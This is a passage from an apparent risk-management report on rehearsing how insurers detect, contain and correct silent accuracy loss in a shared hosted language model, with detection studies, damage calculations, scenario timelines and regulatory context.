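Chauvin and colleagues found a higher rate with the border-input method. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The period was short, the endpoints were different and the alarm was more sensitive, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more frequent. One of the eight is certain, because Together AI's public changelog records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

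A scenario designer can reasonably assume one change per endpoint per year for an open model at a hosting company, but that rate is probably too high for a pinned model from OpenAI. Neither study measured whether the changes made the models worse, so the designer can't use these rates as the frequency of silent degradation.

### A changed model may not be a worse one

Sensitive tests will raise alarms about harmless changes. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) compared models that store their weights as 4-bit numbers with the full 16-bit versions. Judged output quality differed by at most 0.3 points on English prose and on Chinese. Yet compression to 4 bits is one of the changes that Gao and colleagues' test detects well.

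Gao and colleagues also checked how closely their distance measure tracks the gap in accuracy between endpoints. On a set of programming problems, distance explained about 39% of the variation in that gap (*R*² = 0.392). In several cases the distance was large but the gap was small, often because both endpoints got nearly everything wrong in different ways.

An insurer that gets an alarm from a change test therefore still has to run its old claims through the model to find out whether it now sorts them worse. Kaplan's other instrument, from October 2026, shows how to make such a comparison trustworthy. It measures a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or declining powers its task doesn't require. The main tests used 30 questions on each of two tendencies, with every question worded six ways, and another AI model classified the answers. Most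 of the method would work equally well for measuring accuracy.

Testing starts with a *null test*, in which an unchanged model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of two small open models. On the questions about self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An insurer could do the same by having the model sort its old claims twice in one day.

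The next step is to test the instrument on *known doses* of change. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all to find the smallest change the instrument could detect. With 30 questions, this was about three points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. An insurer can't retrain a hosted model, but it could replace a few of the model's answers with wrong ones and check that its alarm goes off.

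Finally, a result of "no change" comes with a bound on how large a change the test could have missed. A provider that tells insurers "we found no loss of quality" gives them little information. It would be much more useful to tell them that it can rule out a rise in errors of more than half a point, since that would exclude the two-point rise in the running example.

Kaplan compared two versions of a model that can reason before it answers, one trained on 75% harmful advice and the other only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the version trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer on self-interest 1.2 points less often, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The version trained on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Only 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the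 model had finished, reduced the gap on self-interest from about 21 points to 5.

An insurer should therefore test its model with the settings it uses for claims and, where possible, again with reasoning off. The size of the effect in large commercial models is unknown. Kaplan deliberately caused the drift in small open models and did not test closed models or providers' updates.

### Which provider faults these tests could have caught

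An update behind an alias is the easiest change to detect because it reaches every request. Any change test that worked on the endpoint would probably have detected a switch from one GPT-4 version to another within a day. The old claims would then have shown whether the new version was worse at sorting them.

A fault that affects a small share of requests is much harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests endpoints by asking for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they produce most often. Detection took about 16 requests when 20% of them went to a clearly different model, and about 64 when 5% did. The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the share affected, so at 0.8% it would be about 400.

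When the two models are nearly identical, the number of tests needed grows instead with the inverse square of the share of requests affected, so a fault in 0.8% of requests takes about 15,600 times as many tests to detect as one in every request. Anthropic's routing error was probably this kind of fault, since the wrong servers ran the same model in a different configuration. An hourly test would have reached those servers about once every five days, and averaging the results would have hidden the unusual one. Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness in Model Equality Testing, which did no better than chance when a compressed copy of the model produced 20% of the replies.

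Anthropic's compiler bug might not have shown up in log probabilities even if Anthropic had published them, because it affected the step that chooses a token after the model has calculated the probabilities. A border-input test might have missed it too. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that many endpoints treat a temperature of exactly zero as a special case. If so, such a test could bypass the faulty code.

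No endpoint test could have detected the Claude Code faults, because they never affected the API. A deployer would have had to send its tests through the product. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, give an idea of how well that might work. They had models make 250 simple choices in all, such as picking a letter or a colour, and compared the results with a stored record, at a cost of less than five cents per test. They then altered the instructions or settings around an unchanged model.

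Their test always flagged large alterations to GPT-6 Sol, such as giving the model a persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged minor alterations in at most 31% of runs and never flagged some of the large ones. A change test run through a product can therefore miss a new instruction. Even a good test would have missed the deletion of earlier reasoning unless the tester had resumed a session after leaving it idle for an hour.

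The table gives a judgement on each type of fault, assuming the deployer tests the endpoint daily with short, separate requests. Nobody ran these tests during the incidents.

| Fault | Change test | Old claims | A more suitable check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model update behind an alias | Yes | Yes, if it affects claims | None needed |
| Misrouting of 0.8% of requests | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | The provider's own tests of each type of server |
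| Occasional corrupted output | Only by luck | Only by luck | A scan of real replies for unexpected characters |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | Uncertain | Uncertain | Comparison with an exact method at the provider |
| Changed settings or instructions in a product | No | No | Old claims sent through the product |
| Repeated summarising of long sessions | No | No | Long test conversations |
| Some machines always weaker than others | No, because nothing changes | No, for the same reason | The provider's own tests of each type of machine |
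| A changed world | No | No | Audits of current claims |

The choice of fault therefore determines what an exercise can test. If the participating insurers already run daily tests, they will all know about an update behind an alias by the second morning, and their difficult decision will be whether the change is bad enough to stop using the model. If the designer wants the fault to last for weeks despite those tests, it should affect a minority of requests or be in a product that the insurers never test directly.

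## Writing the scenario and calculating the damage

A scenario sheet describes the event on a page or two, so that everyone running the exercise works from the same facts. Participants never see the whole sheet. On each day of the exercise, they learn only what people in their position could have known.

### The scenario sheet

The sheet below is for the 200 insurers. The last column shows which parts published cases support and which the designer has assumed, which will help when a participant objects that the scenario could never happen.

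| Item | Entry | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | To speed up replies, the provider lowers how much its model reasons by default | Anthropic did this in Claude Code; moving it to the API is an assumption |
| Onset | Sudden, on day 1 | As in Claude Code |
| Share of requests hit | 100%, at all 200 insurers | Assumes that no insurer sets the reasoning level itself |
| Excess error | Two points, from 4% to 6% | Assumption, similar in size to measured effects of other changes |
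| Groups affected | All claimants equally | Assumption |
| Duration | 34 days to detection, 7 to containment | Audit calculation for the 34 days; assumption for the 7 |
| What each participant sees | A list for each day | The timeline below |

An insurer that audits 20 claims a day needs 34 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Containment is the time from detection until the insurers stop using the degraded model or the provider repairs it. Seven days is a moderate assumption for containment, because OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, while Anthropic's routing fix took two weeks to reach all of Bedrock. The sheet also assumes that no insurer tests the endpoint with old claims. If one did, a fault in every request would show up within about two days.

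A sudden onset is the simplest to run, but a slower one is harder to detect. In a stepped version, the error rate could rise by one percentage point on day 1 and by another on day 21. In a gradual version, it could rise by 0.05 percentage points every day. The table assumes that each insurer starts a round of 680 audits on day 1 and raises an alarm at the 36th mistake.

| Onset | Extra wrong decisions by day 41 | Insurers with an alarm by day 34 |
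| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | 164,000 | 80% |
| Stepped | 124,000 | About 60% |
| Gradual | 86,000 | About a third |

The gradual fault does about half as much damage in the first 41 days, but by then most insurers have noticed nothing and the error rate is still rising.

### The damage formula

For a fault of constant size, the damage is a product of six inputs:

Excess wrong decisions = deployers × daily decisions × share hit × excess error × days × (1 − share caught downstream)

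The excess error here is the rise among the requests that the fault reaches. A designer who enters the rise across all requests must set the share hit to 1, or the formula will count the limited reach of the fault twice. The share caught downstream is the proportion of extra mistakes that someone corrects before they take effect, for instance an adjuster who receives a misdirected claim. With the values on the sheet and nothing caught, the result is

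200 × 1,000 × 1 × 0.02 × 41 × (1 − 0) = 164,000

If people later in the process catch half of the mistakes, 82,000 remain. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are on the sheet.

| Change | New value | Excess wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 164,000 |
| The fault misses insurers on the cloud platform | 150 deployers | 123,000 |
| Claims rise by half | 1,500 a day | 246,000 |
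| The fault reaches fewer requests | 16% | 26,000 |
| The fault is weaker | One point | 82,000 |
| Insurers test the endpoint with old claims | 2 + 7 days | 36,000 |
| Correct answers arrive a month late | 64 + 7 days | 284,000 |
| Auditors see the model's answer first | 114 + 7 days | 484,000 |
| Staff catch half of the mistakes | 50% | 82,000 |

Time to detection has the widest range of any input, and it is also one that insurers can shorten themselves.

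The share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch is easy to overestimate. The reviewers studied by Beck and colleagues caught 31% of the mistakes that they could spot only by applying the task's rules. At that rate, 113,000 wrong decisions would get through. An insurer might want to enter 100% because its staff check the model's output. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published draft guidance on AI that describes such an insurer. It lets a language model help with claims only if qualified staff check the output before anyone uses it.

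### How a milder fault can do more damage

The inputs also affect one another. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) likewise splits an AI-related event into stages and treats the failures or losses at each stage as measurable random variables. It links the stages with copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. The insurers' case doesn't need copulas, because the audit calculation already links the size of the fault to how long it takes to detect.

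| Excess error | Extra mistakes a day | Days to detection | Days in total | Excess wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 128 | 135 | 270,000 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 34 | 41 | 164,000 |
| 4 points | 8,000 | 10 | 17 | 136,000 |
| 10 points | 20,000 | 3 | 10 | 200,000 |

Halving the excess error halves the daily damage but roughly quadruples the number of audits needed to detect it, so the damage before detection about doubles. Damage during the seven days of containment instead grows with the size of the fault. The total is therefore lowest for a fault of medium size, and a designer who wants the most harmful version should try both a small fault and a very large one.

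The effect is strongest when a fault reaches only some requests. If the fault reaches 16% of requests and the duration is unchanged, the formula gives 26,000 wrong decisions. If it lasts the more than three years that a single insurer's audits would need to detect the fault, the formula gives about 766,000. The provider would probably replace the model before then, so the sheet should include a latest possible end date, such as the retirement of the model version.

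### From wrong decisions to money and harm

Some kinds of claims mistakes cost much more than others. Suppose each insurer's 20 extra mistakes a day divide as follows, with invented costs.

| Mistake | Per insurer per day | All insurers, 41 days | Cost of each | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid at once, but needed checking | 10 | 82,000 | £600 overpaid | £49.2 million |
| Sent to an adjuster, but could have been paid at once | 6 | 49,200 | £40 of staff time | £2.0 million |
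| Referred as fraud, but honest | 4 | 32,800 | £150 of investigation | £4.9 million |
| All | 20 | 164,000 | | £56.1 million |

The average insurer loses about £280,000. Suppose adjusters recognise the simple claims, as they probably would, and the fraud teams clear every honest claimant. Staff have then caught exactly half of the mistakes, and the remaining 82,000 are all overpayments. The bill is still £56.1 million, because the staff time and investigations in the table are the cost of catching the other half. Customers complain about a refusal, but few will report an overpayment, so a designer should estimate the share caught separately for each kind of mistake.

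Cost is also a poor guide to who suffers. Wrongful fraud referrals account for only 9% of the cost, but they probably do the most serious harm. An error is reversible if a later correction can put it right in full. A needless review that delays a payment by two days is usually reversible. A wrongful fraud referral may become irreversible if the claimant cannot pay for repairs and damp spreads through the house, or if the insurer passes its suspicion to other companies.

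Suppose that a wrongful referral does lasting harm once it has stood for 14 days. When the insurers stop using the model on day 41, every referral from the first 27 days has done lasting harm, which is 21,600 of the 32,800. If they had stopped on day 14 and corrected the referrals at once, none would have. Irreversible harm can therefore grow much faster than the number of mistakes, and the sheet should give a deadline for each kind of irreversible harm.

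The number of people harmed can also exceed the number of excess errors. In the earlier example of a model update, each insurer missorted 30 claims a day that the old model would have got right, and correctly sorted 10 that it would have got wrong. Over 41 days, the update would harm 246,000 claimants and help 82,000 others. The number of excess errors would be 164,000, but the benefit to the second group does not compensate the first.

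### Wrong answers that stay in the records

Repairing the model does not correct its earlier outputs. If an insurer saves "suspected fraud" in a customer's file, the repaired model may treat those words as evidence when the customer next makes a claim. If one in ten of the 32,800 wrongly flagged claimants claims again within a year, and the old flag causes the model to refer half of them, the fault will lead to another 1,640 wrongful referrals after the repair.

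Training data can prolong the damage in a second way. Suppose each insurer uses the hosted model's decisions to train its own small model. Over a full year of 365,000 claims, the fault raises the share of wrong decisions only from 4% to 4.2%. But if the insurer retrains on day 41 using only the latest 30 days of decisions, 6% of its examples are wrong. In 2020, Instacart shortened its training period to at most ten days to keep up with changed conditions. An insurer that did the same would be more exposed to a recent fault.

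The fault can also raise the error rate that the insurer treats as normal. If staff recalculate that rate from audits made during the 41 days, they get 6% instead of 4%. They would then set the next alarm threshold too high and could miss a second fault of the same size.

The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends checking AI-generated data for accuracy before using it to train another model, and recording how data changes as it moves through a company so that errors are easier to trace and correct. For the insurers, that means saving the model's name, the settings and the date with every decision. Otherwise, they could not tell which flags came from the degraded model. The sheet should list every place where the model's output ends up, and the organisers should ask about those places after participants believe the event is over.

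### A timeline for a loss of accuracy

The timeline uses the sheet's sudden two-point fault. The alarm counts are averages from the audit calculation, while the calls, complaints and queues are invented.

| Day | Extra wrong decisions so far | Provider | Insurers | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,000 | Lowers the default and announces faster replies | Replies arrive sooner and cost less | Sees nothing |
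| 5 | 20,000 | Receives praise for the speed | Each has found about six mistakes in 100 audits, not the usual four | Sees nothing |
| 14 | 56,000 | Gets a few complaints; its benchmarks look normal | Fraud teams report longer queues | Hears about the queues from a trade body |
| 25 | 100,000 | Tells callers that the model is working normally | About 30 have had an alarm | Hears from several insurers |
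| 30 | 120,000 | Starts an investigation | Just over half have had an alarm | Knows that the problem is widespread |
| 34 | 136,000 | Confirms the cause | About 160 have had an alarm | Receives the provider's notice |
| 41 | 164,000 | Finishes restoring the old default | None is still using the degraded model | Asks for plans to correct past decisions |

The first clue looks like an improvement, because less reasoning makes replies faster and cheaper. Engineers normally set alerts for slowdowns, so faster replies are unlikely to trigger one. If a participant asks on day 1 why the bill has fallen, the organisers should answer honestly, even if that ends the exercise early.

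On day 1 the provider has to decide whether to disclose in its announcement that its own tests showed slightly lower quality at the new setting. Its next decision is whether to begin the seven-day repair on day 25, when 30 insurers have called. Beginning then instead of on day 34 would reduce the total from 164,000 to 128,000.

The insurers' first decision, on day 14, is whether to audit more claims. Longer fraud queues are a reason to do so, although they don't prove that the model has degraded. An insurer that doubles its audits to 40 a day from day 15 completes its 680 audits by day 24 instead of day 34. If all 200 insurers did this, they would prevent 40,000 wrong decisions. On day 34, each insurer has to decide whether to stop using the model before the provider has repaired it.

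The supervisor can learn more on day 25 than any insurer can. If the model were sound, chance would rarely produce even one alarm among the 200 insurers by that date, so 30 alarms are strong evidence of a common fault. The supervisor could also ask every insurer for its audit results so far. The 100,000 audited claims would contain about 6,000 mistakes, instead of the 4,000 expected from a sound model. But this works only if insurers have an arrangement for reporting alarms and audit results. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends channels for sharing news of "deteriorating or unusual performance", and also states a preference for performance thresholds that firms set before they see results.

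By day 34 the supervisor has a harder choice, because if it asks all insurers to stop using the model at once, up to 200,000 claims a day will have to be processed another way.

### What changes in a bias version

A model update is a more natural cause of bias than less reasoning, though less reasoning could also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the pinned version expires and every insurer moves to its replacement on day 1. As in the earlier example, the error rate rises from 4% to 13% for the tenth of claimants who write in a second language and falls to 3% for everyone else.

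The overall error rate stays at 4%, so a designer who enters it in the damage formula gets zero. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives 1,800 extra mistakes a day for second-language claimants (200 × 100 × 0.09) and 1,800 fewer for the others. The sheet should list the two figures separately so that they don't cancel out.

If the insurers test the group separately, they need 25 days to detect the fault, and 57,600 members of the group receive wrong decisions by day 32. If no insurer does, they have to learn of the fault from someone outside. For example, the designer could have an advice charity publish a collection of cases on day 90, which would bring the number of members who receive wrong decisions to 174,600 by day 97.

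On day 1 of the timeline, the provider can now truthfully announce that the new model is more accurate for most claimants. The fraud teams' queues may stay the same length but contain different people. Successful appeals are the insurers' best clue if they count them by group, although people who struggle with the language may be less likely to appeal.

The provider's decision also becomes harder, because restoring the old model would spare the second-language claimants nine mistakes a day at each insurer but cause nine more among everyone else. An insurer has to decide whether to record which claimants write in a second language, because it can't compare groups without that information. The supervisor has to decide whether to require the comparison from every insurer, including those that have received no complaints.

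### A control version with a sound model

If every exercise contains a real fault, participants learn that the right answer is to stop using the model. Some groups should therefore receive a control version in which complaints rise but the model is as accurate as before.

The provider again announces faster replies on day 1, but this time it has only improved its serving software. OpenAI's speed-up of GPT-5.2 is a precedent. On day 3 a newspaper reports that insurers' AI is getting worse. Complaints double, but most are about claims that the model sorted correctly. On day 14 the fraud teams again report longer queues, because several investigators are on leave.

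For the first three weeks, participants in the two versions see much the same things. The audits then separate them.

| Day | Insurers with an alarm: degraded model | Insurers with an alarm: sound model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | About 105 | 2 |
| 34 | 160 | 10 |

The ten insurers with false alarms on day 34 have both statistics and complaints to support them, and the provider's denial is the same as in the other version. Only a comparison with the other 190 insurers or a new set of audits will show that the ten are wrong.

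Stopping a sound model also causes harm. If all 200 insurers stopped using it on day 14 and took five days to confirm that nothing was wrong, a million claims would go to adjusters or into a queue without preventing any extra mistakes. The organisers should assign the versions at random and not reveal until the end that a control exists.

### What supervisors have asked for

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs who scrutinise financial policy, called for AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran AI-specific cyber or market tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Because its request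 concerned markets, it would not cover a claims model that gets more answers wrong. In a parliamentary answer on 3 February, a Treasury minister described stress testing as a key tool of the Bank (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services*, 2026).

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had already named four areas of AI risk in April 2025. They included greater use of AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, and dependence on AI providers. In the Bank's reply to the MPs, Breeden rejected their charge of a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI.

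Besides the cyber and operational tests, the reply described two projects. One examines how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and the other simulates trading agents that might all react alike. Neither concerns a loss of quality in a shared model. The reply also included the Financial Policy Committee's latest assessment that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly.

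The tests the Bank of England has started concern outages and market shocks. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a voluntary exercise, launched in April 2026, about disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. An industry group simulated a similar cloud failure in October, according to Business Quarter, and financial authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating during several AI-related incidents at once. Claims Journal reported that the Bank's current exercise on private markets includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development.

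The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recognises the problem most clearly. Its *Presentation on the FSB Sound Practices for AI Consultation Report* lists "inadequate or degrading AI performance" as a risk separate from cyberattacks and from dependence on outside suppliers. In its draft guidance, the FSB asks firms to monitor for degradation and drift, and to explore joint scenario tests with AI providers.

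But the draft's advice to add AI to scenario tests appears under cyber and technology risk. In its example, from a British industry library, a criminal uses AI to create fake staff accounts and then steals data and money. Where the draft discusses performance, "stress testing" means giving a model extreme inputs to see when it fails, which tests the model but not the people who rely on it. The board published the final version in October as 12 voluntary practices, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

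None of these published tests or proposals describes a shared model that keeps answering but is wrong more often. Firms' own tests are unlikely to cover this case either. KPMG (2026), which sells advice to banks, said more than nine in ten banking executives believed they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. About half had run only one scenario test for it, and more than a quarter had run none.

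A supervisor could test for silent degradation within an existing exercise programme. In an exercise about a cloud outage, firms switch to a backup model, and the organisers could make that backup the model that is silently getting more claims wrong.

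## Rehearsing the response and judging the result

Participants in the exercise have to confirm that quality has fallen, limit what the model does, switch to something else, restore the model and correct past decisions. To compare the cost of their options, suppose that each insurer's model marks 600 claims a day for immediate payment, sends 350 to an adjuster and refers 50 to the fraud team. Checking a claim by hand costs £40. The two-point fault costs an insurer £6,840 a day, using the invented cost per mistake given earlier.

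### Confirming the loss

When faults are rare, more than half of alarms can be false. A round of 680 audits has an 80% chance of detecting the fault if it is present and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. If the fault is present in one round in 20, genuine alarms occur in 4% of rounds (0.05 × 0.8) and false ones in 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), so only 46% of alarms are genuine.

A second sample of 680 claims removes most of the doubt. If it also crosses the limit, the probability of a fault rises to 93%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 15%. The insurer can draw this sample immediately from claims the model sorted in recent weeks, as long as the claims that set off the alarm are left out.

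| Choice on the day of the alarm | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the fault is real | Extra wrong decisions if real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send every claim to adjusters for two days while auditors check the second sample | £79,200 | £79,200 | 0 |
| Keep using the model for those two days | £27,200 | £40,880 | 40 |
| Wait 34 days for the next regular round | £0 | £232,560 | 680 |

With a 46% chance that the fault is real, checking quickly while the model keeps running is the cheapest choice, at an average cost of about £33,000. Waiting for proof at the normal pace is the most expensive, at about £106,000, and the third option averages about £79,000. The insurer can also run its old claims through the endpoint within hours. A bad result would help confirm the fault, but a good result would not rule it out, because the fault may affect only a minority of requests.

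### Limiting use

Sending every claim to adjusters is hard to justify on cost alone, even when the fault is certain. It adds 650 manual checks a day, which cost £26,000, to avoid £6,840 of damage. Even if the adjusters also corrected all 40 of the model's ordinary mistakes, at the same average cost per mistake, the total saving would be about £20,500.

Partial limits are cheaper. An adjuster could check all 50 fraud referrals before anyone acts on them, for £2,000 a day. That is more than the £600 a day spent investigating wrongful referrals, but it prevents the mistakes most likely to do lasting harm. For payments, one £600 overpayment costs as much as 15 checks, so holding a group of payments for checking saves money if the model caused overpayments in more than one in 15. Participants should be able to say which payments they would hold on that basis. An insurer could take both measures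 on the day of the alarm, before it has confirmed anything.

### Switching to something else

*Human review* does not depend on any provider, but few insurers employ enough people to do it for long. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and the adjusters can handle 400, the queue grows by 600 a day and reaches 4,200 after a week. With their normal spare capacity of 50 claims a day, the adjusters would need 84 days to clear it by hand.

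*An earlier version* of the same model already works with the insurer's instructions and software, and past audits show how often it is wrong. It is the natural choice after a bad update, if it is still available. It may not help with a serving fault, because both versions can run on the same faulty servers. The fault on the scenario sheet is a lower default reasoning level, which the insurer may be able to fix more simply by setting the level itself, if the endpoint allows it. An exercise should let a team discover this option.

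*Another provider's model* avoids most of the first provider's faults, but it needs its own instructions and tests. It may also run short of capacity if 200 insurers move to it in the same week. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that AI guidance from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, emphasises portable models, credible exit strategies and the risk of lock-in to one vendor.

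*Stopping* delays claims. It suits decisions that are harmful if wrong and can safely be late, such as a fraud referral, but it is a poor choice for urgent repairs.

### Testing the fallback for quality

A backup model that answers every request can still make more mistakes than the degraded one. If the backup gets 7% of claims wrong and the degraded model gets 6% wrong, switching adds ten mistakes a day while the dashboard shows no problem.

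The insurer can test a backup in advance on old claims with known answers. Suppose the backup's true error rate is 4.5% and the rate to rule out is 6%. By the earlier sample-size formula, the insurer needs about 1,420 claims for an 80% chance of showing that the backup is better than the degraded model. The backup passes if it makes at most 70 mistakes on those claims. The insurer should also count mistakes by group.

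The format of the model's replies also needs testing. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, recommends treating the output format as a fixed contract because a model change is more likely to break the format than the reasoning. It also recommends judging a new version by whether its decisions pass an independent check rather than by how closely its wording matches the old version's.

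Some insurers might keep both models running and send a claim to an adjuster whenever they disagree. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, the degraded model gets 60 wrong and the backup gets 45 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share about three, and disagreements expose the degraded model's other 57 mistakes. If they share 30, disagreements expose only the other 30.

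Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. They are most likely to do so when the cause lies outside both models, such as a new court ruling, a misleading document in the file or a bad instruction the insurer gave to both. Before relying on a second model as a check, the insurer should therefore test it on the claims the first model is known to have got wrong.

### Restoring the model and controlling updates

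When the provider announces a fix, the insurer should test the repaired model before treating the incident as over. Running about 1,700 old claims through the model is enough to detect a two-point rise in errors, so it can also show whether the rise has gone. The insurer can then send a tenth of its claims to the repaired model first, so that if the fault is still there, it adds two mistakes a day instead of 20. The insurer must compare the repaired model's error rate with the 4% rate from before the fault.

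Deployers can apply similar tests to every later update. In April 2026 Chishti and colleagues proposed a system with three parts:

- A *production contract* states what the deployer requires of the model, with a measurable limit for each requirement.
- A *risk-category test suite* groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another.
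- A *compatibility gate* compares each score with its limit and holds back the update for review if any score falls short.

Their example is an assistant that writes software. Code that works with databases must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no reply may contain a security violation. If a score falls short, the deployer changes its prompts or workflow, or activates a fallback, then tests again. An insurer could test fraud referrals, large payments, second-language claims and reply format.

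There is little evidence that this works. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts, ran each three to five times on seven Claude models through the web interface, and collected the replies by hand. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Testing by category can therefore reveal problems that a single score would hide. But no company used the gate on a live system, and the researchers did not measure whether the gate prevented harm or how often it would block a harmless update.

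A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues took as a sign of a silent change at the provider. They also report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so ordinary randomness could explain the failure. The limits in their example were set by intuition, and a small test suite cannot support a limit of zero. Even 125 runs without a failure (25 prompts, five times each) are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.4%.

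A gate can block a change only when the deployer chooses to move from one pinned version to another. A change to the serving layer, or to the model behind an alias, is live before the deployer can test it. The gate can then only alert the deployer, who needs a fallback ready.

### Finding the decisions to correct

By day 41 of the scenario, each insurer has made 41,000 decisions with the degraded model. An insurer can do the look-back only if it saved the necessary records at the time.

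| Record | Why the look-back needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version, as requested and as reported in the reply | Separates decisions made before and after an update |
| Settings and instructions | Shows changes that leave the version the same |
| Full input | Allows the insurer to run the claim again |
| Full output, with any correction by staff | Shows what the model decided and what actually happened |
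| Time, endpoint and platform | Matches the decision to the provider's dates |
| Request number and amount of text processed | Helps to identify requests that the fault reached |

The industrial tutorial also recommends logging the model identifier with every decision. That would not be enough here, because the version never changes. An insurer that relied on the default reasoning level would see "default" in its log both before and after day 1. The number of tokens the model produced would be more revealing, since it falls when the model reasons less.

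When a fault reaches only some requests, the provider has the best evidence of which ones were affected. If faulty servers handled 16% of requests, they produced 6,560 of the insurer's 41,000 decisions, and a provider that has kept its routing records can identify those decisions by request number. If it cannot, the insurer can narrow the search by time and platform. With sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the same server, one bad reply is a reason to check the rest of that conversation. The search should extend a few days past the provider's stated end date, because a fix may reach some platforms late.

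Rerunning the claims through the repaired model narrows the search further. Suppose that, of all the claims, the repaired model correctly sorts 3% that the degraded one missorted, and missorts 1% that the degraded one got right. The two then disagree on 1,640 claims. Adjusters who review only those find 1,230 wrong decisions for £65,600, while reviewing every claim would cost £1.64 million. They must still judge each file themselves, because the original decision was correct in the other 410. The rerun does not reveal the 1,230 mistakes that both versions make, and the model's randomness will add some harmless disagreements.

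The insurer then has to decide which files to open first. Fraud referrals are a good place to start because mistakes there do the most harm and are the most frequent. The 2,050 referrals contain 164 of the extra mistakes, or eight in every 100 files. The 24,600 immediate payments contain 410, fewer than two in every 100.

The order in which a team checks the fraud files also matters. In the earlier example, a wrongful referral does lasting harm after 14 days. On day 41, 1,350 files are past that deadline and 700 are still within it. A team that checks 100 files a day in date order spends nearly two weeks on the 1,350, and by then almost all of the 700 are past the deadline too. If it starts with the oldest files still within the deadline, it finishes all 700 in a week, before any of them passes it. That spares 56 honest claimants lasting harm. The people in the older files still need correction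 and perhaps compensation.

### What contracts promise

In the Bedrock agreement described earlier, AWS promises availability but not accuracy, and OpenAI's API reference sets no minimum accuracy either. Chishti and colleagues point out more generally that providers publish no specification of model behaviour for deployers to test against.

A provider would find it difficult to promise accuracy on insurance claims, since it controls neither the claims nor the instructions. It could more easily promise to give notice of changes to default settings, keep the old version available alongside the new one for a period, and list the requests that a known fault affected. Participants should have the real contract in front of them, so that they do not count on help the provider has not promised.

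### Reporting duties in the EU

Firms with business in the EU may have to report the loss under the AI Act, which sets rules for AI according to its risk, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of financial firms.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to report serious incidents. The provider has up to 15 days after learning of an incident, ten if someone has died, and two in certain widespread or critical cases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). "Provider" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere and can include an insurer that builds its own system on a hosted model and puts it into service under its own name.

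The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. But the duty to report applies only if the drop leads to serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft limits the last category to significant interference on a large scale. Two extra mistakes per 100 claims, spread evenly across claimants, would rarely qualify, but refusals concentrated on one ethnic group might. The Act's high-risk list covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so a model that sorts home-insurance claims is probably outside Article 73.

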